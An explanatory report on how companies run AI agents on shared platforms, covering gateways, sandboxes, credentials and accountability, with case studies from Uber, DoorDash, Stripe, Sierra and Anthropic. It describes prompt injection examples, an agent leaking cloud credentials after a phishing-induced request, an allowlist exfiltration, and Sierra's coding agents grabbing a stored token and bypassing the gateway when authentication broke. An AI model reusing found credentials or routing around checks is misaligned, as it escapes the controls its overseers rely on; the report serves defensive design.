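# Internal agent platforms: how companies run many teams' AI agents on shared engineering infrastructure, and what can go wrong

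## What an internal agent platform is

An internal agent platform is infrastructure that one group in a company, the platform team, builds and runs so that the company's other teams can build, deploy and operate AI agents on it. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a support ticket or changing a database. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a global bank's working definition of agentic AI as software that formulates its own sequence of actions and changes the state of other systems through those actions. These changes can make an agent's mistakes more serious than a chatbot's, which are wrong text that someone may or may not believe. An agent can pay a refund or overwrite a record by mistake,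 and other programs then act on the result.

Shared platforms are older than agents. In cloud software, every application had its own needs for deployment, networking, security and monitoring, which were more than most development teams could master. *Platform engineering is evolving* (2026), from the cloud software industry foundation CNCF, describes how companies responded with internal developer platforms, which are shared tools that one team maintains for the rest. Agents create the same pressure again, but nobody fixes in advance which systems an agent will use or in what order.

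### From one agent to forty

Suppose a company's outage team builds an agent to summarise incidents. The team writes the instructions, picks a model, and connects the agent to the company's code host and error tracker. It stores the credentials for both, pays the model bill, and keeps the agent's logs with its other logs. If the agent misbehaves, the same team notices and switches it off. The blast radius, meaning everything that a single failure or compromise can damage, is roughly limited to what those two credentials can access.

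Duolingo, the language-learning company, describes its own platform using an agent of this kind as a worked example. Its engineers found prototypes easy to build, but each team then had to prepare credentials, copy code repositories, set up tool connections and load project context from scratch. Setting up one production agent could take several weeks.

Duplication grows as more teams build agents. If forty agents each connect directly to ten company systems, the company has up to four hundred connections to maintain. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) explains that without a shared gateway, each pairing of agent and tool at the delivery company would need its own login code, secret handling, tool list, rate limits and logs. Connecting every agent and system to one gateway reduces the four hundred connections to fifty, one for each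 of the forty agents and ten systems.

Besides connections, agents share a runtime, the software and machines that run an agent and keep its state. Duolingo's runtime treats each run as a workflow that saves its progress, so a run that waits for a person or fails halfway can resume. Calls to AI models go through one internal service, which tracks cost and lets the company switch model suppliers without rewriting each agent. Credentials and logs also move to central stores.

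Memory needs more care, because one team may have no right to see another's conversations and files. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform of the same name that lets many teams share an agent's definition but ties each running copy to one user and one task. A message starts the copy. The platform shuts it down after a set idle time, five minutes by default, and keeps its files and conversation for next time. A team or customer whose agents and data must be kept separate from others' on such a system is called a tenant.

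Companies centralised partly to save this labour and partly because they could not see what their agents were doing. Before Uber built a common layer, it had hundreds of one-off integrations and no view of which data its agents were reading, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. Creating an agent at Duolingo now takes about ten minutes. DoorDash's gateway carries millions of tool calls a week from more than thirty agents and services. These figures measure speed and adoption, so they are good evidence that teams want the platforms but little evidence about whether harm has become rarer.

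### Tools and the protocol that connects them

A language model produces only text, so a separate program has to turn that text into actions. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a format for its inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then continues and may call another tool.

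The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for this exchange. The AI company Anthropic released it in 2024 so that developers would no longer need a custom connection for every data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The owner of a tool runs an MCP server. An agent gets a list of tools from the server and then calls one by name. Under the protocol's specification, the list can vary with the caller's permissions, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version they released that month puts the tool's name in the outer header of each request, so an intermediary can allow or refuse the call without opening the contents.

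MCP defines the format of a call, but not which agents may make it, for whom, or with whose credential. Kodwani and Vlasov say DoorDash built more than a protocol connection because of those open questions.

### The path of a request

An engineer asks the incident agent to summarise last night's outage and open a ticket for the follow-up work. The company's login system has already identified the engineer, and a well-built platform sends that identity along with the request.

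The platform then looks up the agent in its registry, which lists approved agents and tools with their owners and settings. Duolingo's sample entry gives the agent's name, purpose, owner ("Incident Team"), instructions, model and output format, and the two tool servers it may use. DoorDash's registry also holds each tool server's access policy and credential type.

The runtime starts the agent from the entry, preferably inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what programs inside it can reach. In *Building an Internal Platform for AI Agents*, Khare sets a demanding standard for sandboxes: disposable files, no production data by default, no outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations, and caps on time, memory and cost. An ordinary container with no outside network access falls short of this standard because it does not by itself isolate the kernel, the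 core of the host machine's operating system.

An agent's tool requests go to the gateway, a service that can check, alter, log or refuse what passes through it. DoorDash's gateway authenticates the caller and checks the agent's permission scope, the set of actions and data it may use, both when the agent requests a list of tools and when it calls one. Filtering the list matters because an outside vendor's server may offer hundreds of tools when a task needs five. A shorter list also gives the model fewer wrong tools to choose from.

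Next the gateway supplies a credential, which the agent itself never holds. DoorDash has four arrangements:

- For an internal service, the gateway passes on the caller's verified identity.
- For some vendors' services, it adds a shared token from its own store. A token is a signed or secret credential; the stricter kinds state who is calling, for what destination and until when.
- For actions on a user's behalf, it uses a grant that the user has approved, much as people let one app into their account on another.
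- For team automation, it uses a service account, an identity that belongs to software and not to a person.

The tool, in this case an MCP server in front of the ticketing system, translates the call into an ordinary request, and the ticketing system creates the ticket. The ticket carries the engineer's name if the request uses the engineer's own grant, or the software's name if it uses a service account, which several programs may share. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber ran into this problem when its systems could identify only a generic service behind each agent's request.

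The audit record comes last. It is a stored entry showing the action, who or what took it, under whose authority and with what result. DoorDash's entries include the tool and the team that owns it, the user and agent, the authorisation decision, any error and, where available, the cost. When one agent hands work to another, a fuller record also includes the actor chain, which is the sequence of people and agents the request has passed through.

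The gateway can check and record only the traffic that reaches it. An agent with open internet access and a copied key could contact the ticketing system directly, without the gateway recording it. A platform therefore needs to limit the agent's network access as well as check traffic at the gateway. Kodwani and Vlasov also warn that teams will bypass a gateway that is harder to use than a copied secret.

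### Prompt injection

Every stage of this path is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. David C compares this with attacks on databases, which engineers learned to stop by keeping commands strictly apart from data. A language model has no such separation to enforce because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

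He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy that no one can fully fix. A confused deputy is a program tricked or misdirected into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The trick doesn't have to involve hidden text. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

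A designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with an agent's tools, and limit those tools by fixed rules outside the model. With a lone incident agent, an attacker could do only a few things. On a shared platform, an agent may read tickets, documents and web pages from many sources, and each new connection adds a place where hostile text can enter and an action that the text might trigger.

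### Where the agents come from

Engineers write some agents in code, using a software kit that supplies the basic loop, memory and logging, and they can control and test each step. Other agents require no code, and a builder creates them by choosing tools, a model and instructions in a form on an internal website. Much of the form's appeal is that employees who do not program can build agents, but this also means that the people requesting access rights may have little experience with them.

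Background coding agents work unattended on their own copy of a code base and return a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. They rely heavily on sandboxes, test suites and build machines, and less on live business systems. Stripe's agents, which an engineer can start from a chat message, are a well-known example.

Agents bought from a vendor come with much of their infrastructure built in. Ali and colleagues note that the buyer does not control the product's layers for orchestration, memory, governance and tools. The bank in their study had a panel score ten platforms, mostly commercial, from vendors' demonstrations, and the scores reflected presentation as much as capability. The term "agent" also covers a wide range of systems. Most of the corporate deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were workflows in which a person had fixed the order of the steps and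 a model filled in some of them. Such workflows are easier to predict and are enough for many tasks.

### Who answers for what

According to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, after a failure the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) summarises the coalition's remedy as five layers, from business use to model provider, with exactly one accountable party for each activity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a catalogue that spreads 247 control objectives across five roles in the supply chain. A company with its own platform fills several of those roles, so it also has to divide responsibility among its own teams.

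DoorDash's arrangement suggests how responsibility could be divided. The platform team is responsible for keeping the shared identity checks, credential storage, limits and records working. The product team is responsible for its agent's purpose, instructions and choice of tools, and for how the team uses the output. Security staff set the central policy, revoke access and investigate. A vendor is responsible for defects in the model, agent or tool it sells, within the limits of the contract.

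In practice, several teams can share responsibility for one failure. If the incident agent copies a customer's address into a ticket that the whole company can read, the product team gave it poor instructions, but the security team may have approved too broad a policy and the platform team may have failed to enforce a narrower one. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to make a human accountable for an agent's behaviour, even when the agent makes decisions autonomously over many steps. Duolingo's sample registry entry names a team as owner, but a company following the Australian advice would also want to name a person.

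| | One agent for one application | Agents on a shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | A few credentials, which the product team holds and understands | Credentials for many systems in a central store; policy sets each agent's scope |
| **Failures** | Damage reaches the application and whatever its credentials open | A fault in the runtime, gateway or a common tool can reach many teams; so can a repair |
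| **Records** | Logs stay with the application, in the team's own format | One format for all teams, but attribution depends on identity surviving every step |
| **Responsibility** | Mostly one team, plus its vendors | Platform, product and security teams, plus vendors, each with a part |

Engineers disagree about how to get the benefits of the right-hand column without its dangers. Some think every tool call should pass through a single central gateway. Others would isolate each agent in a sandbox tight enough that it can act freely inside. A third group would give teams separate runtimes on a small shared base. Salesforce's approach is close to this, with teams running their own reasoning engines on common infrastructure.

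The remaining position is that ordinary access control, properly applied, is enough. Supporters can cite advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to manage agents within established cyber security frameworks, although those agencies also ask for controls specific to agents. Tallam (2026) disputes this position in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, arguing that existing systems check one request from one caller at a time, while an agent may act for a chain of people and programs and do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted.

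## The case for one central gateway

Supporters of a central gateway want every call an agent makes to a tool or an AI model to pass through a checkpoint that the agent does not control. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) traces this idea to two computer networking research systems, SANE and Ethane. SANE replaced a mixture of firewalls and access lists with one central server that decided which machine could reach which service, and the network's switches enforced its decisions. Ethane's designers argued that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. On an agent platform, prompt injection can override a rule in an agent's instructions, but a gateway outside the agent can still block a forbidden call, whatever led the model to attempt it.

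Central checks are also easier to keep consistent. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that a gateway applies the same rules whichever agent an employee prefers, and moves the burden of security from individual users to specialists. But it also adds a network step to every call, which can slow the agent down. Sampath gives a newer reason in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Coding agents can now help a team write a tool server quickly, so the scarce resource is a trusted way to deploy it. Sampath would have security staff approve one shared platform and let teams build inside it, instead of examining the same foundations for each server.

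### Uber's starting point and scale

Uber, the ride and delivery company, has described its gateways in unusual detail. Somasundara and Tehrani (2026), who lead its agent platform, presented the system at a conference in New York on 2 April 2026. Uber had more than 10,000 internal services, and each team building an agent had to work out how to reach the ones it needed, so one-off integrations multiplied. Engineers also had no good way to tell which existing connections were reliable. In *Uber Shares What Happens When 1.500 AI Agents Hit Production*, Pelivanovic gathered from the talk that Uber worried less about deliberate misuse than about an agent accidentally doing serious damage faster than anyone could react.

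Uber's published figures use different units and are easy to misread. In an April 2026 talk, the speakers counted more than 1,500 agents active each month and more than 60,000 agent executions a week. But they also said that "thousands" of agents built with Uber's no-code tool alone were active each month, and Mathew and colleagues wrote in May that thousands of internal agents had adopted the company's identity system. The speakers did not explain the difference, so 1,500 is best read as a rough minimum.

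*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reported on 27 August that Uber's agents execute "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs, more than 30,000 times a day. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Axios, 2026) called these executions tasks. The weekly equivalent, more than 210,000, can't be compared with April's figure for agent executions to measure growth, because one agent run may use several skills or none. Medisetty instead measures growth by weekly requests from agents, which rose 9.4 times between February and August.

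Uber's numbers are self-reported, as are the other companies' accounts discussed here, and none of the companies compared teams that use a gateway with similar teams that do not. The accounts show that a central gateway can work at this size, but they do not measure its effect on safety.

### How a service becomes a tool

Uber did not ask the owners of 10,000 services to write tool servers by hand. *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*, a transcript of the April talk, sets out an automated process:

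1. A crawler reads the files in which each service defines its interface. They list the operations that the service offers and the data that each one takes and returns.
2. A language model turns these definitions into tool descriptions, working from the names and programmers' comments in the files. The system saves the results in a central store.
3. The gateway picks up the stored definitions and offers them to agents as MCP servers.
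4. The engineers who own a service decide which of its tools agents may use, and they can rewrite the descriptions.
5. Each edit creates a pull request, which security software scans. If the scan finds no problem, the system attaches the report, commits the change and updates the store.

Uber also rescans its code periodically for risky patterns and for operations exposed by mistake. A central registry lists the available servers and their versions. The platform team has shut down the one-off test environments that people had set up on their own.

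Owners seem to have exposed only part of what the crawler can reach. By August, Medisetty counted more than 1,000 MCP servers behind the gateway, including outside vendors' servers, compared with more than 10,000 internal services. The comparison is rough because one server could cover several services, and Medisetty's post elsewhere calls the same thousand "tools".

Uber's products for building agents narrow the choice further. In Agent Builder, the no-code product, a person can pick individual tools from a server and fix some of their inputs in advance. For instance, the builder of an agent that posts a daily summary could fix the destination channel so the model doesn't choose it. Engineers who write agents in code use a second product, where they set the same limits in a configuration file. Uber's customer support agent runs on that product.

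Coding agents also connect to the gateway, including the commercial products Claude Code and Cursor and Uber's own background agent, Minions. Stripe's coding agents are also called Minions but are a separate system. Uber's Minions produced about 1,800 code changes a week in April. The Agentic AI Foundation says 95% of Uber's engineers use Minions, but in the transcript that figure covers all of the company's coding agents.

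### What the gateway does during a call

Suppose an agent is investigating why some riders paid twice for one trip. It requests payment records from the gateway with a short-lived token that names the engineer and the agents involved. The gateway checks the token and the permissions of both engineer and agent, then forwards the request to the payments service. Before the result reaches the agent, a redaction service removes personal information such as phone numbers.

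If the agent next tries to change a setting that could bring down the payments service, the gateway blocks the call. It can do this without determining whether the agent misunderstood the problem or followed hostile text in a support ticket. The gateway also logs and traces its operations.

Uber turns on authentication by default for sensitive data and checks tools from outside vendors more strictly than internal ones, according to Mathew and colleagues. It bases its tool policies on its own risk classification and makes them mandatory for systems it considers high-risk. An agent could therefore still make a harmful change to a service that Uber had not classified as high-risk.

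### A separate gateway for model calls

Calls to models carry a different danger, because agents send documents, tickets and conversation history to a model that often runs on another company's machines. Uber therefore sends these calls through a second gateway, which it built before it had an agent platform. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) reported in July that close to 30 teams were sending the gateway 16 million queries a month. According to AI Engineer's *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (2026), by mid-2026 it handled more than 100 million requests a day from over 800 projects, nearly 200 times the earlier rate.

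The model gateway checks who is calling, replaces personal data with placeholders, and runs five specialised models that look for safety and policy problems. It also records the user, project and team behind each request. According to the 2024 post, a name in a prompt becomes a label such as ANONYMIZED_NAME_0, and the gateway puts the real name back into the model's answer.

At first, redaction alone could take several seconds on a prompt of a few thousand tokens (word fragments), until Uber switched to a faster detection model and cut the delay by more than 80%. By 2026, the whole series of checks reportedly took under 100 milliseconds. Redaction can also remove information the model needs, which is harder to fix. A model cannot answer "Who is George Washington?" after the gateway has removed the name. If the gateway stores answers for reuse, the same question about Abraham Lincoln looks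 identical after redaction and may get the wrong stored answer.

PayPal also separates model calls from tool calls. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that controls which models people and programs may use, and a companion system that controls tools. They argue that direct connections to model vendors fail in a large company because long-lived keys spread through applications, code becomes tied to one vendor's format, and no one can limit total spending or see all the traffic. With the gateway, applications hold only internal credentials, so a leaked configuration file does not expose a vendor's key. Access rules and budgets follow the company's reporting lines and move with a team when the company reorganises it.

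For sensitive uses, PayPal can replace personal data with realistic substitutes in the same format. The model then receives a sentence with a plausible date instead of a blank, although a false birth date could still produce a wrong answer about someone's age. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that detection is probabilistic and that the system reduces exposure but does not guarantee that every sensitive value stays inside the company.

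Their design also shows the risks of relying on one gateway. If the service that checks access fails, the gateway rejects requests instead of letting them through unchecked. This protects data better, but a long outage would stop AI work across the company. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, which would limit such outages to about five minutes a year. A security breach can also affect many teams at once, because the gateway holds or brokers their credentials. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM, a popular open-source model gateway.

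Unlike companies that keep tool and model traffic apart, the software company Solo.io sends both through its own gateway product, with separate rules for each (Sun, 2026, *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io*). Routing model calls through the gateway let the company see for the first time what each employee's use cost. As of April 2026, it still planned to add finer control over individual tools.

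### A gateway at a smaller company

Pelivanovic thinks companies smaller than Uber face the same problems once more than two teams share tool servers and nobody owns access to them. Sierra, which builds AI agents for other companies, built its gateway with only about one and a half engineers, according to persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary*. In the first week, the gateway had one user and one tool, which returned the user's identity and access level. By the sixth week, 80% of the company was using it each week. In the latest figures, it connects to 45 services and 89% of employees use it.

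Sierra's main worry was that an agent might read one customer's internal procedures and reuse them in work for another. The company already kept customers apart in its production systems, but the gateway also gave agents access to chat channels and internal documents, which often aren't labelled by customer. *Building Sierra's MCP Gateway* (Sierra, 2026) describes a check in several stages. Ordinary code lists the customers that a piece of data might concern. A fast AI model narrows the list, and a slower one decides which customer the data concerns and how sensitive it is. Once an agent has read sensitive data about one customer, the gateway blocks sensitive data about another in the same session.

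The check sometimes blocks harmless requests, and some work, such as investigating an incident, requires data about several customers. In those cases the user can approve the access through a separate channel, and the gateway records the approval. Sierra's legal and compliance staff agreed to a company-wide launch once this system was in place.

I find no better argument for a shared gateway in any of these accounts than this check,

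 because the owner of a single tool cannot know what an agent has read from all the others.

The team that builds a central gateway can share the work with other teams. As requests grew, the gateway's builders at Sierra were connecting products they never used and could not properly test, so they handed each connection to a "service owner" who knew the product. In July 2026, nearly two-thirds of the changes to the gateway's code came from people other than its two original builders.

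### Calls that go around the gateway

Sierra's account also gives the clearest examples of agents bypassing the intended route. When the gateway's authentication broke, as it sometimes did during development, the coding agents helping to build it read a working token from a local database and carried on. When a tool server did not follow the protocol, they wrote their own web requests and reported success. This happened in a development environment with no attacker involved, but it shows that an agent may bypass the intended route simply because that is the easiest way to finish a task.

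Some bypasses of the gateway are deliberate. Sierra first connected GitHub, which hosts its code, through the gateway, but agents spent too long sorting through hundreds of tools. Sierra now gives its internal agent a read-only token for certain code repositories and lets it use GitHub's ordinary command-line program. It made a similar choice for Amazon's cloud services. The narrow token limits the damage an agent can do, but the gateway no longer checks each request.

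Uber had the same problem and addressed it without bypassing the gateway. Medisetty reports that loading the descriptions of more than 100 tools had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session. Agents can now type a short command instead, and a program finds the right tool and calls it through the gateway. A company can therefore use fewer tokens and still keep central checks.

DoorDash discourages teams from bypassing its gateway by making it convenient to use. Kodwani and Vlasov say that a team can register a new tool server in minutes without filing a ticket, and more than 200 servers are now behind the gateway. Convenience can persuade a busy team to use the gateway, but it will not stop an agent from bypassing it once the agent has found a usable credential and an open network route.

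Traffic that reaches the gateway may still not carry enough information. Uber considered putting a proxy between its agents to track who had asked for what. Mathew and colleagues found that a proxy alone could not do this, because the record has to start inside the agent's own software. Uber built the tracking into its development kit and then had to help teams with older agents migrate.

### Calls whose purpose is unclear

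A request for a customer's trip history looks the same whether an agent is settling a refund or following a malicious instruction. Uber's tokens identify the people and agents involved in a request but not its purpose, which Mathew and colleagues leave for later. Permit's *Uber Just Published the Agent Identity Blueprint* calls purpose the missing part of the design, though Permit is a vendor with a commercial interest in saying so.

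Malepati (2026) proposes that agents declare their intent to the gateway, since it is the only component that every call passes through. This would help catch honest mistakes, such as when an agent says it is preparing a report and then tries to delete a record. It offers less protection against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent could declare a harmless purpose.

Sierra relies more on limits that people set beforehand. An automated workflow that uses customer data must list the customers and tools it needs before it runs. For one especially sensitive kind of data, a separate model first rewrites the agent's question so that it does not ask for sensitive details, and the gateway then returns a summary instead of the original records. Neither measure requires the gateway to determine why the agent requested the data.

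### Tool descriptions that mislead

The quality of Uber's automated descriptions depends on the names and comments they come from. If a programmer never noted that cancelling an order also issues a refund, the language model has no reliable way to add it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) lists incomplete explanations and bloated text among the known defects of software documentation, and applies the same concerns to MCP servers. MCP itself offers little help because it treats each tool as a black box and includes no assessment of its risk (*Agent-First Tool API*, 2026).

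Uber responds that service owners can correct the text, and that developers can write a special version of a tool for a particular workflow. Uber also scans for risky descriptions, but a scan is unlikely to catch a fluent description that is wrong, and the speakers gave no error rate. In April, Uber was still planning to add quality scores to its registry. In July, DoorDash had not yet introduced its own checks for risky descriptions.

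*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on how gateways present tools. Four of the seven gateways tested gave the agent a full list of tools at the start, and the other three made it search for the tools it needed. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model completed about 86% of ordinary tasks with either design. Attacks hidden in tools or in the data they returned succeeded 47% of the time with full lists and 31% with search. When 1,500 irrelevant tools were added, the text agents processed at each step rose to about 233,000 tokens with full lists, compared with 13,000 with search.

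The weaker GPT-5.1 completed only 48% of tasks in the same software when it used search, compared with 75% when it used full lists. The main results come from a single run. Every agent in the study used a gateway, so the results don't measure how much safer a gateway is than direct connections. Almost all of the security benefit came from keeping malicious tools out of the model's input. When a legitimate tool returned data containing hostile text, the two designs did about equally badly.

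## The case for isolating each agent and letting it act freely

A gateway has to check an agent's calls one at a time, and a harmful call can look just like a harmless one. Supporters of isolation would rather limit in advance what each agent can reach, so that it can do little damage, and then let it work without asking permission. Anthropic describes this as supervising what an agent is able to do instead of what it does.

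Part of the argument rests on how people respond to approval prompts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each file change, system command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). After Anthropic added a sandbox that confines changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default, prompts fell by 84%.

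Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that repetition itself makes people less careful.

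Isolation also works when the user's own instructions are harmful. In another Anthropic test, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them outside the company. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt would have gone to the same deceived employee. Running the agent on a machine with no credentials and no way to send data outside the company would have prevented the leak.

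An automatic reviewer is the main alternative to both prompts and isolation. Anthropic's version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models running with this reviewer, and none succeeded. Bullen (2026), who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, still prefers containment. In *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, he argues that no defence against prompt injection is certain to work. In the March version of the talk, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026), he argued that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high.

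In the competition results that Bullen showed, the best model failed 1.5% of the time, and models have improved greatly since then. But zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the attacks had been tuned against an older model. For a company that runs tens of thousands of agent tasks a week, the remaining risk is worth containing.

### Stripe's disposable machines

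Stripe's *Minions*, a pair of posts from February 2026, describes the best-known example. Stripe's coding agents, called minions, run on "devboxes", cloud machines the company built for its human engineers before coding agents existed. Each devbox holds a recent copy of Stripe's code and the software needed to test it. Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes prepared so a new one is ready within 10 seconds. Engineers often use a separate devbox for each task and may have half a dozen running at once.

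The devboxes belong to a test environment and have no real user data, no connection to production services (the live systems that customers use) and no open internet access. Stripe therefore gives a minion full permissions on its devbox and turns off confirmation prompts. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the engineer can discard the devbox.

An engineer's laptop is much harder to make safe for agents than an isolated environment. Banda, Hwang and Kodwani (2026), in *Delegating Engineering Work To Cloud-Based Agents*, point out that a laptop usually holds login keys, connections to the company network and tools that are already signed in. Their employer, DoorDash, moved its agents' work to a platform called Flux, which runs them in small virtual machines. Each machine has its own kernel, unlike an ordinary container. DoorDash aims to have 95% of these machines ready, with code and tools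 installed, in under five seconds. Flux automated 130,000 engineering tasks in one month of 2026.

Isolating its agents cost Stripe little because the devboxes already existed. A team with one agent for one application would have to build a test environment and a supply of clean machines for that agent alone, and might reasonably settle for weaker isolation. On a shared platform, many teams split the cost of both.

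### From a chat message to a pull request

In Stripe's 2026 *Developer keynote*, by Bu and Rajpurkar, Bu started a minion on stage. A colleague had noticed that a documentation page still carried a "public preview" badge for a product about to launch in full. Bu asked the agent in a chat channel to remove the badge and pasted a link to the page. Stripe describes the usual course of such a request:

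1. Before the model starts, ordinary code follows links in the chat thread that look relevant and fetches their contents.
2. The platform assigns a devbox. The agent, a modified version of the open-source coding agent goose, reads the thread and any instruction files for the parts of the code it visits.
3. The model finds the right code and writes the change.
4. Fixed code runs linters, which are programs that check for style problems and common errors. This takes less than five seconds.
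5. The system sends the change to shared build machines, which run the relevant tests from a suite of more than three million. If a failed test has a known automatic fix, the system applies it.
6. If other tests fail, the model gets one chance to repair the code, and the build machines test it again.
7. The minion prepares a pull request. The engineer who made the request inspects it and asks another engineer for a review.

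Stripe calls the program that directs this sequence a blueprint. At steps such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", the model chooses its own actions. Steps such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" run ordinary code without calling a model. The agent can therefore choose how to write the change but can't skip the linters. A blueprint can also give the model different tools and instructions at each step.

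Teams write their own blueprints for unusual jobs, such as a change across the whole code base that is too irregular for a simple script. DoorDash's equivalent is a "playbook", a file that sets out a task, its permitted tools and its expected output. As a team learns which parts of a job are predictable, it can move them from the model to fixed code.

Stripe stops after two rounds of the full test suite because each round takes time, computing power and model use, and further attempts help less. If the second round fails, the branch goes back to the engineer. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory* suggests that the cap is also a response to the load on the build machines, since AI has increased the rate of code changes. The cap seems mainly meant to control costs, though it also limits how long an agent can keep rewriting code just to make tests pass.

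By mid-February 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that minions had written entirely, up from 1,000 ten days earlier. People reviewed all of them. *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026), the summary of a May talk by the posts' author, puts the number in the "thousands". Minions were still a small part of Stripe's AI coding. In March, engineers created more than 57,000 pull requests with AI help, about ten times what minions would have merged in a month at the February rate.

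Port's list of Stripe's published metrics does not include how many minion runs engineers discard or how many merged changes later cause faults. The weekly count is good evidence that isolation makes unattended coding practical, but weaker evidence that the code is safe.

### The tools that reach outside the sandbox

For most of this work, the agent has to read tickets, internal documentation and test results, so its machine can't be completely sealed. Stripe supplies these through Toolshed, a central MCP server with nearly 500 tools for internal systems and outside services. Hundreds of Stripe's agents can use it, including no-code agents and chat bots. When an engineer adds a tool, it becomes available to all of them at once.

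Stripe's claim that a minion's mistakes stay on one devbox is therefore only partly right. It holds for files and programs on the machine, but if a tool can edit a ticket or send a message, a mistake can affect things outside the devbox. Tools can also leak private data even when the machine has no open internet access. Bullen gives the example of an agent that writes confidential information into a public Google Doc. The claim that minions have no access to real user data may also need qualifying, since a ticket can quote a customer.

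Stripe's first safeguard is to give its agents, called minions, a small set of tools by default. Engineers can add groups of tools for their own minions, so the default reduces exposure but doesn't set a firm limit.

Stripe also has a separate control that stops minions from using their tools for destructive actions. The *Minions* posts do not explain how it works, but Bullen's talk describes the rules Stripe applies to its agents more generally. The first is meant to prevent leaks, which are a danger when an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside (the "lethal trifecta"). Many of Stripe's agents need private data, and nearly all read text that an attacker could have influenced, so Stripe restricts outside communication. Its automated checks flag any service that calls an AI model, and that service must pass a stricter review before it can open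 an outside connection.

To prevent harmful changes, Stripe also requires a person to review sensitive actions, including changes to production systems and messages to large groups. An attacker needs only untrusted content and an agent that can take such an action to cause a harmful change. Each tool has labels showing whether it changes production, how sensitive its data is and whether it broadcasts data within the company. Software uses these labels to decide whether to ask for approval. Toolshed can also refuse to write to documents that belong to accounts outside Stripe.

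Approval prompts therefore return, but for far fewer actions. In March, Stripe was still experimenting with ways to make them less tiring, such as collecting requests in a queue while the agent continues, or letting the agent make reversible changes immediately and offering an undo button. The system also depends on accurate labels, because if an engineer marks a dangerous tool as harmless, the agent can use it without anyone seeing a prompt.

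Bullen acknowledged a larger gap, which is that agents increasingly write their own code to call internal services directly, without going through a labelled tool. Stripe was working on a proxy that would intercept every connection leaving a sandbox and apply similar labels to the services themselves. Minions are less exposed because a devbox cannot reach production services. For agents that work closer to live systems, Stripe would need both a sandbox and something very like the central gateway that Uber and DoorDash use.

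### Permitted destinations that leak

Many sandboxes have an allowlist, a list of internet addresses that the agent may contact. Anthropic learned of a weakness in this approach through Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people less able to judge technical commands. The original version ran in a virtual machine and could see only a folder the user had chosen. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload the folder's contents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist.

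Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so the agent can no longer use someone else's account. As InfoQ notes, an agent allowed to contact an address can use every function available there. A company platform has the same problem with code hosts and cloud storage, where an attacker can open an account as easily as an employee.

A sandbox also has to restrict access to files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access can send out the keys it finds, while one with unrestricted file access can change the machine's settings and escape the sandbox. It also matters when the tool reads a project's files. Claude Code once read a project's settings file before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the file could contain a command that ran at startup. Claude Code now delays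 reading that file.

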